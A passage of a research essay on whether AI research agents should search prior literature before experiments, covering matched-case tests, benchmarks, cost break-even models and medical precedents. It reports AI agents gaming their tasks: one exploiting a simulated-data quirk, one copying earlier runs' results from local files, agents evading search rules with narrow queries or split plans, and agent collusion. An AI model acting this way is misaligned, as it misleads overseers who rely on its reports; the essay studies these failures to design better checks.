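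No study seems to have directly tested whether reading first narrows what research agents try. The nearest evidence comes from Ann and colleagues, who found that only one arrangement kept its benefit in mixed teams. In that arrangement, agents wrote their solutions independently before another agent combined them. The benefit was only 0.016, and the agents were reading one another's solutions, not the literature.

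Planning before reading also has two limits. A model that learned the standard papers in training can reproduce the standard approach without opening any of them. An agent may also favor its own draft plan and later search only for evidence that supports it. Writing several different drafts would help with the second problem, as long as the agent doesn't choose one before it searches.

A team could instead let only some of its agents read. If three of five agents read the literature, the team benefits from published methods and keeps some chance of an unusual start. The separation won't last if all five see the same leaderboard, because the other two can copy a published method as soon as it scores well. Results from the seeded teams suggest this could happen within about 20 methods, so the agents would need to work separately for longer than that.

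Giving each agent different papers may be better than giving some agents none. Wang and colleagues found that varied reading lists usually increased the total range of ideas in the 2025 models. Every agent would still know something about the field. A shared survey like the one Chen and colleagues used avoids repeated work, but it gives every agent the same background. A team could keep the survey for datasets, baselines and known pitfalls, and divide the papers that propose solutions among the agents. *FlowPIE* (2026) describes a related system that searches for more papers as its ideas develop and keeps groups of ideas separate. It produced more diverse ideas than two earlier systems, but it differed from them in both search and grouping, so either could be responsible.

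Restarting with a fresh context has the best evidence of improving results, although that evidence concerns an agent's own history. Opening a new conversation may not be enough. Chen and colleagues' agents began a fresh session for every method and still converged, perhaps because each session started with the same survey, leaderboard and file of past attempts. Deleting the files too, as Tan and colleagues did, removes more of the influence but also the record of what failed. An agent could then repeat its own failed experiments, the kind of waste a prior-work check is supposed to prevent.

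One compromise is to hide the record from the agent while it drafts a new plan, then show it the record before it runs anything. The agent could likewise read published papers after drafting its plan and before running anything.

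## How to test an agent's judgment about prior work

Suppose the agent planning the warmup experiment finds a paper, drops the experiment and trains a good model. The good model doesn't show that dropping the experiment was the right decision. The paper may have been wrong, and the model may have turned out well only because warmup mattered little for it. An agent can also make the right decision and still get a bad result because of a bug.

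### Why the final score is a poor test

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) show in *ResearchGym* how poorly a result can reflect the decision behind it. They took five problems from 2025 conference papers, kept each paper's data, baselines and scoring scripts, and removed its method. The agent, running on GPT-5, had to beat the baselines. In some runs, they gave it a short description of the removed method's core idea, which is roughly what a perfect literature search would have returned.

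The hint often made little difference. On a reinforcement-learning problem about reusing past experience, the agent planned a faithful version of the idea, but its code never produced the artificial data that the method needed. The agent's version scored 71, against 3,395 for the baseline and 4,101 for the original method. On a problem about learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, the run with the hint reached 78.5% accuracy, slightly below the best run without it (80.4%) and well below the baseline (86.8%). The hint helped on a problem about splitting materials-science text into units for a model to read, but the result was still below the baseline.

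Anyone who looked only at the scores would conclude that most of these ideas were bad, but the original researchers had already shown that they worked. The best models are now far ahead of GPT-5 and make fewer coding mistakes, but even a small chance of a bug makes a score a noisy measure of how good a decision was.

Citations are no better as evidence, because a model can settle on a plan first and then look for quotations that fit it. In the KnowMe experiment on reading lists, every source cited in the usable plans came from the list the model was given, and about 95% to 98% of the quotations matched their sources word for word. That rules out invented references, but the model could still have chosen the quotations after settling on the plan.

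### Matched cases

A better test keeps the task fixed and changes only the prior work the agent can find. Each task needs a decisive paper, one that should change the agent's plan if its evidence is sound.

In the warmup example, the agent first drafts a plan to compare several warmup lengths on a model with seven billion parameters. The testers save the draft, and the agent then searches a library that exists in three versions:

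- In the sound version, the library contains a paper showing, with many runs on a model of similar size, that warmup length makes no difference with the agent's planned settings. The agent should drop the comparison or change it.
- In the flawed version, the paper has the same title, style and conclusion, but it reports only one run per warmup length, so random variation could have hidden an effect. The agent should keep its plan.
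- In the empty version, the paper is missing. The agent should keep its plan here too, and it should not claim that its search proved the work new.

The testers then read the logs and score four things: whether the agent searched, whether it found and opened the paper, whether it changed the plan when it should have, and whether it kept the plan when it should have. A change counts only if the paper supports it. For example, an agent that reads the sound paper and then switches to a different dataset has changed its plan without using the evidence.

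Making the flawed papers takes care, because a clumsy edit would be easy to spot. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) describes one method. A language model extracts a paper's chain of reasoning, picks the most important finding and alters it so that it no longer supports the conclusion. The model then carries the change through the rest of the text, and a judge model checks that the result is still plausible. Automatic reviewers generally missed the flaws, so the method can produce a test that is hard enough to be useful.

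The testers also need a rule for scoring agents that run a small pilot before deciding. A pilot is often the best response to a doubtful paper, so it should count as correct in the flawed version. But an agent that ran a pilot in every case would then score well without judging any of the papers, so the test should also report the resources each agent used.

Finally, somebody has to establish the right decision. For small experiments, the testers can run both plans, so the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of them. Kanke's experiments cost about three dollars each, so this is affordable.

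### Two agents with the same plan-change rate

Suppose testers write 40 tasks and run all of them in the sound and flawed versions and 20 of them in the empty version as well, for a total of 100 cases. The table shows invented results for two agents.

| Library | Cases | Right decision | Plans changed by agent A | Plans changed by agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound paper | 40 | Change | 34 | 18 |
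| Flawed paper | 40 | Keep | 4 | 20 |
| No decisive paper | 20 | Keep | 2 | 2 |
| All | 100 | | 40 | 40 |
| Right decisions | | | 88 | 56 |

Both agents change 40 of their 100 plans. If each also changes 10% of its plans when it reconsiders them without reading, both have a plan-change rate of 30 percentage points (40 minus 10). But agent A makes 88 right decisions and agent B makes 56. Agent B would have done better by ignoring the literature, since an agent that never changed a plan would get 60 right.

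The number of right decisions depends on how many cases of each kind the testers include. Testers can avoid this problem by measuring the share of plans an agent changes after a sound paper minus the share it changes after a flawed one. Agent A scores 85% − 10%, or 75 points. Agent B scores 45% − 50%, or −5 points, about what it would get by tossing a coin whenever it found a relevant paper. An agent that always changes its plan, or never changes it, scores zero.

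Testers need the logs to tell bad judgment from bad searching. Suppose agent C also changes only 18 plans in the sound version. Its searches return the paper in 26 of the 40 cases, and it opens the paper in 20 of those, so it acts on 90% of the sound papers it reads. If it also changes its plan after only two of the 20 flawed papers it opens, its judgment is about as good as agent A's, and its developer should work on the search tool. The testers can confirm this by repeating the test with the papers given to agent C directly.

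One hundred cases are enough to tell these agents apart but not to detect small differences. The margin of error is about 14 points on agent A's score of 75 and about 22 points on agent B's score of −5.

### An experiment that changed one sentence

The closest match to this test comes from finance. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had three commercial agents analyse simulated market data and decide whether a signal could be used to time investments. Each agent received the same data under three sets of instructions. One set was neutral, one added a sentence saying that prior research indicated a genuine signal, and one added a sentence saying that timing was very unlikely to work.

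The table shows how often each agent concluded that the signal was real, across 160 datasets in which the signal explained between 0% and 2% of the variation in returns.

| Agent | Sceptical sentence | Neutral | Optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

One sentence about prior research changed the conclusions by 29 to 53 percentage points. Some change is reasonable, because earlier findings should count for more when the new data are weak, as they are when a signal explains 2% of the variation. But the optimistic sentence also produced more positive conclusions when there was no signal.

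This experiment shows that claims about prior work can strongly influence an agent, but not whether the agent judges them well. The sentence named no study that the agent could look up, and its quality never varied, so an agent with excellent judgment might have moved in the same direction as one with none.

In the same experiment, Terra sometimes cheated with forecasting models that exploited a quirk of the simulated data. It did so in 17 runs with the optimistic sentence, 19 with neutral instructions and five with the sceptical sentence. Removing those runs would have distorted the comparison, because the instructions themselves may have affected how often Terra cheated. The researchers counted each one in the way least favourable to their finding, and a matched-case test should treat its cheating runs the same way.

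### What present benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks of research agents score the finished work. ResearchGym does this with the original papers' own scripts, so the scores don't depend on a judge's taste. GPT-5 beat the strongest baseline in only one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. In that run, GPT-5 used its own approach and also beat the original paper's method.

The scores also don't depend on whether the agent looked at any prior work. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave their agents tools for searching papers and the web, and strongly encouraged them to use the literature, but the agents rarely did. In more than 20 runs on the problem about forgetting, every method combined the same two standard techniques under a different name. The researchers learned this by reading the transcripts and could not have learned it from the scores.

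Designers of benchmarks that grade whole papers have to decide what the grader can see. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* introduced ResearchArena, in which three agents wrote 117 papers. An automatic reviewer that read only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, just above its estimate of 5.42 for the average human submission to ICLR 2025. When reviewing agents could also inspect the code and logs, the average fell by 0.85 points. The text-only reviewer was also bad at distinguishing accepted human papers from rejected ones. It scored accepted papers only 0.25 points higher, compared with 1.52 points for human reviewers.

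ResearchArena's reviewing agents look up every reference online, and the audit found invented references in 8% of Codex's papers and 72% of Kimi Code's. However, the human auditors did not assess novelty because they considered it too subjective, so no person systematically checked whether a paper repeated published work.

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them linked to US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The scientists also listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the paper didn't match its code or reported numbers that contradicted the logs.

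Lee and colleagues required various files and records, which could include a timestamped plan written before the evaluation runs. Of the 135 submissions, 128 fell short on at least one required item. The standard is very strict, since a submission fails if it misses a single item. GPT-6 Astra satisfied 97.8% of the integrity items and 83.6% of the scientific ones, and 11 of its 15 submissions passed the integrity check. The results still matter for anyone who plans to rely on an agent's account of its own decisions.

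Into the Unknown assigns every agent a research direction, so it doesn't test whether an agent can judge if a direction is worth pursuing. It comes closer to testing whether an agent will change its plan. The researchers read the transcripts of 64 attempts and found 34 in which the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement, then reported the shortfall or carried on with a weak solution instead of trying to fix the problem. But the evidence in those cases came from the agents' own results, so they don't show whether an agent would also ignore evidence from a paper.

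In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, two researchers graded papers that agents had written on the researchers' own questions. They praised the literature reviews but rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One of them found that the agent's paper largely repeated methods from two earlier papers. Grading only the literature review would not have shown that the agent had failed to use it to avoid duplication.

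A few benchmarks test decisions more directly. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compared 456 agent runs with the choices made in 152 papers that ICLR had selected for oral presentation, and found that the agents often failed to recover the key ones. This treats the authors' choice as the right answer, although another choice might have worked as well. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) avoids that assumption by reporting how often a model agrees with the original authors, how often it consistently prefers something else, and how often its choice is unstable. This separates unstable choices, which are clearly a problem, from consistent disagreements, which might be good ideas.

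*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) deals with the problem of bugs by having the same coding agent carry out the experiments for every model. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results. A model that reaches a human expert's score with half the compute gets a multiplier of two. For the best models, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so results from early 2026 may understate what agents can do now. TasteVal doesn't vary the prior work, but a matched-case test could also use one coding agent for every model.

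*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark closest to this subject, tested agents on 500 decisions about AI research, such as which direction would gain momentum or which bottleneck to attack. The agents could search only a library of papers published before a cutoff date. The researchers separately scored whether the library supported an agent's reasoning and whether its decision matched later developments.

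In ForeSci, Tian and colleagues found that agents with research tools supported their decisions better than a simpler search system did, but their decisions matched later developments only slightly better than those of the same models working from memory. The agents often cited relevant papers and still chose the wrong problem or the wrong remedy. Adding a check between the evidence and the decision reduced these errors. ForeSci measures how well agents turn evidence into decisions, which most benchmarks don't, but it never removes or alters a paper, so it can't show which paper led to which decision.

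### Predicting which idea will work

An agent with good research judgment should be able to predict results better than chance. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested this by describing two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asking which would score higher. Its system was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished projects, compared with 50% for guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembled 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards to train such systems.

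Predictions this modest can still help an agent that has more ideas than it can test. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) added a model that chose which candidate an agent should run next. The agent's average score on a benchmark of machine-learning problems rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the model could also run small pilots before choosing.

Researchers can also use forecasts to measure what an agent learned from reading. They can ask the agent, before and after it reads a paper, how likely an experiment is to succeed, then run the experiment. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. If an agent gives a 60% chance and the experiment succeeds, its score is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. If reading raises the forecast to 80%, the score improves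 to 0.04. Over many experiments, an agent with good judgment should have a lower average score after reading a sound paper and should barely change its forecasts after reading a flawed one.

Kanke made a similar comparison. Agents that had read a source paper, inspected its code and searched the literature forecast the results of experiments they proposed. Fresh copies of the same model forecast the same results from only the source paper and the written proposals. The agents' extra research didn't measurably improve their forecasts. Their average Brier score was 0.192, which was 0.006 better than the fresh copies', with an uncertainty range from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse.

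The design may partly explain this. Each proposal had to be detailed enough for another agent to carry out, so it may have passed on much of what the first agent had learned. Kanke also found that agents tended to rank experiments in the order they had written them. They ranked the first experiment on the list highest in 47% of cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Anyone who tests an agent's choice among plans should therefore shuffle the plans first.

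### Who grades the decision

When nobody can run the experiment, someone has to judge the plan, and experts often disagree. In *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), experienced researchers compared AI safety proposals written by a model. Their estimated agreement before discussion was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussing disagreements in pairs and keeping only strong preferences raised it to 68%. Keeping only pairs of proposals with a large gap in scores raised it to 77%.

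The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the final labels 60% of the time. Another researcher would agree with them roughly 77% of the time, so that is a fairer benchmark than 100%. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test gives little evidence about which model has the best judgment. Baig and colleagues also kept only the cases on which experts agree, which leaves out the hard decisions where an agent's judgment might matter most.

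Conference reviews have the same weakness on a larger scale. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. One accepted paper is therefore weak evidence of an agent's good judgment, especially if the developer doesn't say how many of the agent's other papers failed.

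Model judges are cheaper than experts but only partly agree with them. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected more than 6,000 votes from 105 researchers on pairs of research proposals. Fourteen model judges matched the researchers' overall preferences between 59.5% and 72.6% of the time, and only three exceeded 60% on feasibility. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 1,099 proposals from ICLR submissions to test whether models could recognise unsound methods. According to Kanke, the models were strongly biased towards approval.

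Some judges also rate model-generated ideas above ideas from people, as the earlier comparison of research questions from models and from published papers showed. This is a particular problem for testing prior-work checks, because if reading improves a plan by making it more modest and specific, a judge that rewards bold proposals will give it a lower score.

In *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026), one system read papers from before June 2023 and wrote 100 research ideas, and the same model wrote another 100 without reading anything. A model judge gave the two sets almost identical overall ratings, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10, but rated the ideas written without reading as more novel and more likely to have an impact.

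Jiang then compared the ideas with 27,589 papers published over the next 30 months. An idea scored zero if no later paper was similar enough to it. Otherwise, it received the score of its best match:

score = 0.6 × citations (scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if the paper appeared at a top venue

By this measure, the ideas written after reading scored 2.5 times as high, averaging 0.297 against 0.119. Among them, those the judge considered most novel tended to score lower. One vague proposal to apply game theory to AI alignment got 8 out of 10 from the judge and matched no later paper.

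Scoring ideas against later papers relies on what was actually published instead of opinion, but it has its own bias. An idea that nobody pursued gets zero, even if it was excellent. The method also favours ideas that resemble ordinary papers, which reading papers is likely to produce. The advantage ranges from 1.1 times at a loose matching threshold to 3.8 times at a strict one. The formula also weights prestige heavily. A match with a top-venue paper that almost nobody cited scores about 0.4, while a match with a paper from another venue needs two-thirds of the maximum citations for the same score.

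The model that generated the ideas had training data up to December 2023, six months after the cutoff, so that data could have included some of the later papers. This exposure may have raised both scores, but it is less likely to explain the gap between them because both sets of ideas came from the same model.

Graders do better with narrow questions. Lee and colleagues checked their automatic judge against the scientists who had set the problems. The judge and the scientists agreed on all 41 points about whether a submission had met its stated goal, but on only 64% of the points they could compare about scientific quality and impact. No submission met every condition, so the perfect agreement mostly shows that the judge can recognise failure. Consistency also varied between judges. Across four gradings of each of 52 submissions, GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time for 86.5%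 of them, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5.

In a matched-case test, the testers decide in advance what the agent should do, so the grader only has to compare two versions of a plan and report whether the agent made the specified change. People can quickly check a sample of those reports without having to agree on whether the research is exciting.

### When the agent can look up the answer

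An agent with web access may find the answers to the test online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of this leakage. A search may return links that reveal the benchmark's name or a question's number. It may return material about the question that narrows down the answer. At worst, it returns the answer, and the agent only has to copy it.

Leakage can come from local files as well as the web. While setting up ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues caught an agent searching the computer's files for data it had failed to generate. The agent found folders from five earlier runs and copied their results. The researchers isolated the workspaces before the final runs.

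One defence is to block pages. ResearchGym blocked 160 addresses connected with its five source papers, about 32 per paper, including code repositories, project pages and copies on other sites. Missing one could give away the method. Blocking also prevents the agent from ever finding the paper that would have made its work unnecessary, a drawback shared by the planning and proof tests described earlier.

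Another defence is a date cutoff. ResearchGym's web search returned only pages from before October 2024, and ForeSci turned off the web and gave its agents a library of 6,580 papers. An agent working under a cutoff can't use recent methods or software, though these may be what it most needs to look up. A small library is also much easier to search than the real literature, so a test that uses one is weak evidence of whether the agent would have found the paper by itself. A search cutoff also doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

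Evaluators can let agents use the open web if the test problems are unpublished. Lee and colleagues chose research directions that, as far as the original authors knew, nobody had published. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* used questions from two papers that were not yet public, supplied by the papers' authors. Such problems are hard to obtain, because each needs a willing expert, and they become unsuitable once published. One of the two papers has since come out, and agents can now find it.

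They also test only half of an agent's judgment about prior work. If nobody has published an answer, the agent can show that it uses related work well, but not that it recognises when somebody has already answered the question. Kanke used source papers less than about two months old, which has a similar drawback because the agents had little follow-up work to find.

Testers have less to hide in a matched-case test, because the agent is supposed to find the decisive paper in the sound version. Leakage here means that the agent finds a description of the test, or the original of a paper that the testers have removed or altered. The testers could pass each search through to the live web and filter the results, removing the original paper and inserting the flawed copy where necessary, so that the agent would face a literature of realistic size.

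This works best with papers that came out after the model's training and that few others have discussed. Hundreds of later papers describe a famous paper's results, so even with the original removed, the agent could notice that the flawed copy disagrees with them. The test would then measure its ability to spot a forgery. This means the test can't cover old, well-known work, which agents may handle quite differently because they remember it. Testers should also keep the flawed copies inside their own search tool, since other research agents could find them on the public web and rely on them.

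## When a check should be compulsory

A matched-case test measures how often an agent finds the paper it needs, how often it judges that paper correctly and how often a bad paper misleads it. A developer can combine those rates with the price of a search to estimate which projects warrant one.

### When a search pays for itself

A check saves money only if several things go right. Somebody must have published work that should change the plan, the search must find it, and the agent must read it correctly. A check can also lose money, if a paper misleads the agent into dropping or spoiling a good plan. A search is worth running when

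(p × r × j × S) − (m × L) > c

Here p is the chance that prior work exists that would change the plan, r is the chance that the search finds this work if it exists, and j is the chance that the agent then reads it correctly. S is what the right change saves. L is the loss if the search misleads the agent, m is the chance that it does, and c is the resources the search uses.

No study has measured all of these for one agent, so the values here are invented. Let p be 0.3, r 0.5, j 0.8 and m 0.05, and let a search cost $10. Suppose the right change saves the whole cost of the project and a wrong one loses the same amount.

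In a hypothetical set of 100 projects that cost $1,000 each, prior work that would change the plan exists for 30. The search finds it for 15, and the agent reads it correctly for 12, which saves $12,000. Papers mislead the agent in five projects, which loses $5,000. The searches cost $1,000 in total, so checking leaves the developer $6,000 better off.

For a single project, the expected gain from searching is 7% of the project's cost (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.07). A $10 search therefore breaks even on a project that costs about $143. For a $3 experiment, the expected gain is only 21 cents, so the search loses $9.79 on average.

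The break-even point is sensitive to the inputs. Each row of the table changes one of them.

| What changes | Project cost at which a search breaks even |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $143 |
| The search costs $1 | $14 |
| Plan-changing work exists for 60% of projects | $53 |
| The search misleads the agent 1% of the time | $91 |
| The search finds the work 25% of the time | $1,000 |
| The right change saves half the project's cost | $1,000 |
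| Plan-changing work exists for 10% of projects | Never |
| The search misleads the agent 12% of the time | Never |

In the last two rows, no project is large enough to justify the search, because savings and losses both grow with the project and the losses are at least as large. The row for a 25% chance of finding the work probably understates the value of searching, since a search that finds fewer useful papers should also find fewer misleading ones.

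Dropping a good idea may lose more than the project's cost, because a good idea is often worth more than the experiment that tests it. If the loss is more than 2.4 times the cost of the experiment (0.12 / 0.05 = 2.4), the search in this example is never worth doing either.

### One review for many runs

Sharing one review spreads its cost over many runs. At $4 an hour, a full run by the five researcher agents that Chen and colleagues used would cost $960, not counting the graphics chips. That is $6.40 for each of about 150 scored methods, so a separate $10 search for every method would cost more than the agent's time on it.

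Suppose instead that the four librarian agents each spend four hours on the shared survey (another invented figure). At $4 an hour, the survey costs $64, or 43 cents per method. If the survey helps each method as much as a separate search would, the break-even point falls from $143 to about $6.10, so the survey would just about pay for itself even on methods this cheap.

That is the favourable case, because the librarians write the survey before the plans exist and may miss a paper that a plan needs. If the survey has only a 25% chance of containing that paper, the break-even point rises to about $43. A shared survey therefore works best when an agent also runs a quick search for any plan the survey doesn't cover, as Chen and colleagues' researchers do.

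Sharing also concentrates the risk of error. If 150 plans each had a separate 5% chance of going wrong because of a misleading paper, seven or eight would probably go wrong. If all 150 rely on one librarian's reading of one paper, there is a 5% chance that they all go wrong. The average loss is the same, but comparing the runs would no longer reveal the mistake. With little extra work, a second librarian could reread the few papers that most plans depend on.

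### What happened when medicine required reviews

Medicine has much more experience with rules of this kind. In a systematic review, researchers gather all the studies that meet criteria fixed in advance, assess their quality and summarise their findings. Since at least the late 1980s, medical researchers have argued that nobody should start a clinical trial without first reviewing earlier trials in this way. A redundant trial wastes money and exposes patients to risk for an answer that already exists.

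The trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery, show how far duplication can go. *Redundant trials can be prevented* (Kim and Hasford, 2020) summarises a 2005 analysis by Fergusson and colleagues, who added the trials in order of publication and recalculated the combined result after each one. By the twelfth trial, published in 1992, the odds ratio for needing a transfusion had settled at 0.25. If half of untreated patients need a transfusion, that ratio means one in five treated patients needs one.

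Fergusson and colleagues counted 64 trials up to 2002, so 52 came after the answer was settled, although some of those had probably started before then. On average, the reports cited only 20% of the relevant earlier trials. The largest trial was 28 times the size of the median one, but only seven of 44 later reports cited it.

At least one later trial of aprotinin was worthwhile, however. The early trials had settled whether the drug reduces transfusions, but not whether it was safe. Researchers later ran a large trial comparing aprotinin with alternative drugs, and stopped it early because more of the patients on aprotinin were dying. A rule that rejected any new aprotinin trial as a repeat would have blocked this trial too.

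Trial reports in other fields of medicine also cite little earlier work. Robinson and Goodman (2011), in *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, looked at 1,523 trials published between 1963 and 2004. The median trial report cited 21% of the earlier trials of the same treatment. Of the 1,101 reports that had at least five earlier trials to cite, 23% cited none and 23% cited one. The median number cited was two, regardless of how many earlier trials there were. The trial researchers may have known about trials they didn't cite, so these figures don't show directly how many plans a check would have changed.

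The share of trials that are redundant is also hard to estimate. Kim and Hasford describe an analysis of Alzheimer's drugs in which 5.6% of post-approval trials were redundant by a lenient standard and 42.6% by a strict one. In the example above, a search would never pay for itself if p were 5.6%, but it would for any project above $83 if p were 42.6%. Duplication is only one reason to change a plan, so p should be somewhat higher than the share of redundant trials.

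#### Rules made by funders

The UK's National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) expects applicants to justify a new trial with existing evidence. Jones, Conroy and colleagues (2013), in *The use of systematic reviews in the planning, design and conduct of randomised trials*, read the files of 48 trials that one of the NIHR's programmes funded between 2006 and 2008. Of these, 37 cited a systematic review and 20 used one in planning or designing the trial.

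In *Using systematic reviews to inform NIHR HTA trial planning and design*, Bhurke, Cook and colleagues (2015) examined 47 of the same 48 trials and concluded that 42 had used a review. They also examined 34 trials funded in 2013 and found that all of them had used one. The table shows the main uses each team counted.

| What the review informed | Jones and colleagues, 2006–08 (37 trials) | Bhurke and colleagues, 2006–08 (42 trials) | Bhurke and colleagues, 2013 (34 trials) |
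|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of treatments to compare | 6 | 38 | 32 |
| Choice of outcome | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Length of follow-up | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Adverse events | 9 | 7 | 1 |

Most of the disagreement comes from the first row. Bhurke and colleagues, some of whom worked at the NIHR's own coordinating centre, counted many more cases in which a review helped justify the comparison. By 2013, then, every applicant could point to a review that supported running the trial, but few had used one to decide the details. A similar rule for agents is likely to lead to the same argument over what counts as using a paper.

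The funding boards never recorded in their minutes whether an applicant had cited or used a review, but the programme's staff did check, running their own updated search before each proposal reached the board. Neither study can show how many redundant trials the requirement prevented, because Jones and colleagues could not see the rejected applications, and a researcher who abandons an idea after reading a review never applies.

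#### Rules made by journals and ethics committees

Since 2015, *The Lancet* has required authors to describe the evidence they considered before starting a study. The journal applies this rule after the trial is over, so it can improve the report but can prevent a redundant trial only if researchers plan for the rule before they start.

Journal rules that require authors to cite earlier systematic reviews may not make them more likely to do so. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined 4,003 trials for which a relevant review had been available for at least two years. The share that cited one rose from 35.5% in 2007–08 to 71.8% in 2020–21. Authors cited a review in 61.3% of trials in journals that explicitly required it and 56.0% in journals with no such rule. After adjusting for other differences, Jia and colleagues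 found no association between having a rule and citing a review. They suggest that journals weren't enforcing the requirement. Only 142 trials appeared in journals with an explicit rule, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

Ethics committees can require a check of earlier research before a trial begins. In 1997, Denmark's national committee began to require applicants to submit a full systematic review, but Danish law no longer mentions one. Under the European Union's regulation on clinical trials, applicants must cite relevant work and summarise its findings. Kim and Hasford argue that this isn't enough, because a list of references doesn't show that anyone analysed the evidence or used it to design the trial. They want applicants to show that real uncertainty remains and explain how earlier research informed the design. They also warn that committees need enough staff to examine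 the answers.

Even researchers who know of a review may not follow its recommendations. In 2000, a systematic review of ways to prevent the pain of injecting the anaesthetic propofol cast doubt on the need to test another painkiller for it. It recommended that new trials use the best known treatment as the comparison or include children. Researchers then ran 136 more trials, and the number per year did not fall. Nearly three-quarters of them cited the review, but only 36% followed either recommendation.

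In a survey that Kim and Hasford describe, 62 of 84 trial specialists thought that a pooled analysis of earlier trials should inform the decision to run a new trial, but only 42 had used one that way. The main obstacle was lack of time, which matters much less for an agent that can read 50 papers in an afternoon. The next most common was a belief that the new trial was the first in its area, and an agent can easily make the same mistake when its search finds nothing.

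### A search that missed a fatal risk

Ellen Roche was a healthy 24-year-old technician at Johns Hopkins University's asthma centre. In 2001, she volunteered for a study there of how healthy lungs protect themselves, in which participants inhaled hexamethonium, an old drug for high blood pressure. She fell ill within a day and died within a month.

According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, the researchers relied on PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and one current textbook, and found no problem in either. Older textbooks and other databases did describe serious lung complications. Testing Treatments' *Could checking the evidence first have prevented a death* explains that PubMed then reached back only to 1966, while reports of the lung damage dated from the 1950s. Later papers cited those reports, so following citations might have led the researchers to them.

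The evidence the search found was also misleading. To show that people could safely inhale the drug, the lead researcher relied mainly on a 1978 study at the University of California, San Francisco. After Roche's death, the university announced that two volunteers in that study had become ill, one seriously, and that the researchers had never reported the illnesses, according to California Healthline's *UCSF 1978 Study Didn’t Report Outcomes*.

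Requiring only a search would have changed nothing, since the team could show it had done one. A rule for hazardous work has to specify where to look and how far back, and treat an empty search as a lack of information, not as permission. Roche's case also included a warning that no literature search could have supplied. An earlier volunteer in the same study had developed persistent breathing symptoms, which the investigator put down to a cold.

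### Four rules for agents

Suppose a team of agents plans 100 experiments at $5 each, ten at $500 each and one at $20,000. A developer can compare the rules using the invented rates from the first example.

**Searching every time** costs $1,110 for the 111 searches and saves $1,785 on average, for a net gain of $675. Nearly all of the saving comes from the 11 larger experiments. Searching before the 100 small ones costs $1,000 and saves $35.

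An agent can satisfy this rule with one query that is too narrow to find anything. If its developer rewards it for finished experiments, it has a reason to do so, because a search that finds nothing lets it start sooner. The best protection is to give the search to a different agent that has no stake in the plan, much as the NIHR's staff run their own search before a board meeting. A log of the queries would also help if somebody reads it.

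If agents search only before experiments that cost more than $143, they run 11 searches, and the net gain rises to $1,640. The exact threshold matters little here, because checking only the $20,000 experiment would still gain $1,390.

An agent could stay below the threshold by splitting a $2,000 plan into 20 runs at $100 each. It might do this without intending to evade the rule, since running experiments in small steps is often good practice. The threshold should therefore apply to an agent's total spending on one question. The software that allocates computing time should add up the cost, because the agent's own estimate may be too low. A threshold for risk is harder to automate, because an agent that rates its own experiment as harmless is answering the question that the check is supposed to examine.

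For many small experiments on the same topic, sharing one review of prior work takes the least effort. But an agent can comply in form only, by citing the review and then carrying on with a plan the review never considered. A review also goes out of date, which can happen within a few months in a fast-moving field. Developers could give each review an expiry date and require an agent to name the entry closest to its plan. If no entry is close, the agent needs to do its own search.

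The agent should record the closest earlier work it found, how its plan differs, and what it changed in the plan or why it changed nothing. This is close to what Kim and Hasford want from applicants for clinical trials. Recording this adds little work to a search and lets readers dispute the agent's reasons.

But an agent can write the reasons after it has chosen a plan, and requiring a minimum number of references wouldn't prevent that, as the propofol trials show. It would be more useful to have the agent state, before it searches, what finding would make it change the plan. A developer can then occasionally plant a paper containing that finding in the search results, as in a matched-case test, and see whether the agent changes the plan.

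The threshold and the record work best together. The threshold limits the number of records, so people have a chance to read some of them, and the record lets them check more than whether a search took place. A shared review can supply the background for both.

#### Instructions and gates

A developer can write any of these rules into an agent's instructions or build it into the system as a gate. Some evidence supports building it in. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites an experiment with simulated markets in which enforced rules cut severe collusion between agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while written instructions against collusion brought no reliable improvement. Collusion is a different problem from skipping a literature search, but in both cases the agent may do better by its own measure if it ignores the instruction.

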